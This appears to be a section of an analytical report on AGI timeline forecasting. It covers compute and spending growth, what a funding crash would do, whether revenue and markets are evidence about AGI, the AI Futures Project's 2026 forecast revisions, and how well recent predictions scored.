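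If AGI is most likely to arrive while inputs are growing fastest, the chance of reaching it in any one year should fall once growth slows. Many forecasts follow this pattern. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI Futures Model, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His probability takes five years to rise from 10% to 50%, but more than 50 years to rise from 50% to 90%. The second rise is slower partly because of doubt about the current approach to AI and partly because growth in inputs is expected to slow.

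Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the best-supported version of the argument for compute. Once frontier labs use most of the chip supply, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. That would be possible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth.

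Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in one year and companies keep buying the same number each year, the stock still grows by two-thirds the next year and by 40% the year after. Chips also get about 30% more cost-effective each year, and researchers can keep finding better methods with the compute they have.

The expected date of the limit has also shifted. In early 2025, scaling training runs tenfold beyond $10 billion seemed to require data centres costing more than the largest technology companies' annual profits. Four of those companies are now on course to spend nearly $700 billion in one year. AI agents may similarly loosen the limit on researchers. The argument shows that growth has to slow at some point unless AI transforms the economy first, but 2030 is only a rough estimate of when.

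### What a funding crash would do

How much a crash delays AGI depends mainly on whether growth recovers afterwards. Suppose a crash leaves labs with half the compute and half the researchers they would otherwise have had, and both then grow at their old rates. If returns to research (k/b) are 1, algorithmic efficiency also ends up at half the level it would have reached, so effective compute is a quarter of what it would have been. At 16-fold growth a year, effective compute quadruples in six months, so the crash sets labs back by six months.

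If compute and staff stop growing for two years and then resume their old growth, AGI arrives up to two years later. The delay is shorter if AGI was already close, because algorithms keep improving for a while with the existing compute and staff. The worst outcome is a permanent drop in the growth rate. Permanently halving the growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale doubles the time left until AGI, whether that was two years or 20.

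A halving would be a severe case, because the chips that labs already use would still exist. If some companies failed, their suppliers would have spare capacity that the survivors could rent cheaply. Anthropic has large reserves and could be one of the survivors, while OpenAI would probably have to cut back sooner. A crash would slow growth more after a few years, when the cancelled data centres and chip factories would have opened.

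The cause of a crash would also matter. If investors left because interest rates rose or a heavily indebted cloud company failed, forecasters should expect less compute but would have no new reason to doubt the technology. If investors left because several expensive models in a row had disappointed, forecasters would also have evidence that AGI was further away. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, could cut the supply of compute even if investors stayed enthusiastic.

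A moderate chance of a crash has a small effect on the average forecast date. For example, a 20% chance of a two-year delay adds about five months. The possibility of a crash matters more for the probability of late dates, which forecasts that simply extend a trend tend to underestimate.

### Whether markets and revenue are evidence about AGI

Funding affects forecasts because it pays for research and may also reveal what well-informed people think AI will soon be able to do, though it is easy to exaggerate how much it reveals.

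Revenue is better evidence than share prices, because customers pay for what models can do now. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a simple forecast that extrapolates frontier AI revenue until it roughly equals the whole world economy. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion in late 2025, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August 2026. Revenue growing from there at the same rate would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031, or in spring 2030 at the much faster pace of the first eight months of 2026.

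Every earlier industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. Nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, and revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a lab sets aside for customers. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly flat for two months in autumn 2026, while AI research was speeding up.

The AI Futures Project has nevertheless started using revenue in its model. The August 2026 version relates a leading company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with revenue growing about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. This is safer than extrapolating revenue over time, since slower growth in compute delays both the scores and the revenue. But it assumes that customers will keep paying for improvements as they have so far.

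Share prices and valuations depend even more on factors other than capability. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. A forecaster would have concluded that AGI was on schedule if they used revenue, but late if they used the valuation.

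Share prices can even fall on news that should shorten AGI timelines. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because DeepSeek seemed to have made a strong model cheaply. If that had been true, algorithms would have been improving faster than expected, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. The fall reflected investors' worries about Nvidia's sales, not a forecast about AGI.

Interest rates are a more direct test of what investors believe. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect AGI to make them much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill them have even less. Either belief should push up long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates. Rates were low enough at the time for them to conclude that investors did not expect AGI within 30 years. That could mean AGI was far off, or that most investors hadn't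 thought about it. Technology that could justify the later surge in spending was already close to release, which suggests that many hadn't.

### The forecast revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' own forecasts alongside the model's results. Their median dates for an Automated Coder moved steadily closer between December 2025 and August 2026:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
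|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In December, the group's new model had moved the forecast in the other direction, putting automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had. About two years of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

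AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several reasons for the April revision, including METR's revised time horizons, results from three new models, and a shorter estimate of the time horizon's doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. These reasons had little to do with investors' mood, but Kokotajlo's change was a judgement that excitement about a new model could have influenced.

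By August the group preferred a different method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts with an estimate of how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The calculation is easy to follow, but it relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys and shares their weaknesses.

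The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

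They estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The figure matches METR's numbers, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to turn this speed-up into a date. Extrapolating recent gains in research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that employees report gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data and several rely on figures from Anthropic.

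The forecasts also depend on how much of the acceleration came from the surge in spending. Tadepalli attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of less than 1.4 (2^0.44). If Tadepalli is right, a forecast that extends Anthropic's recent progress assumes that the company can keep raising its research compute above its earlier trend. Simple trend lines have the same problem, which these forecasts were built to avoid.

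The August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither set accounts for the chance that governments or labs will choose to slow down, so they are not directly comparable with forecasts that do.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people have overreacted. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and thinks many forecasters were reacting to evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

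### How recent forecasts have done

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

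The results below come from Todd. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
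| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | Anthropic: about $65 billion |

Revenue now pays for much of the labs' compute, so a forecaster who expected too little revenue would probably also have expected too little compute, and therefore slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe an earlier survey about 2025 whose respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. The errors in predicting revenue and test scores may share a cause, though, since better models than people expected would have raised both.

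Todd made the opposite mistake about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than half of that in August. Financial forecasts can therefore be too high even when AI progresses faster than expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

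The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

Eighteen months is a short period for judging forecasters, and most of the questions concern tests that AI companies work hard to pass. Someone who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may still expect AGI too soon. Todd's explanation for the misses is still useful. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Kokotajlo made a similar bet in December 2025, expecting a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up most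 of the labs' training compute. Both were sensible responses to a surge that might have been temporary, and would have worked well if funding had fallen sharply. Instead, spending kept rising and AI began to do more of the research.
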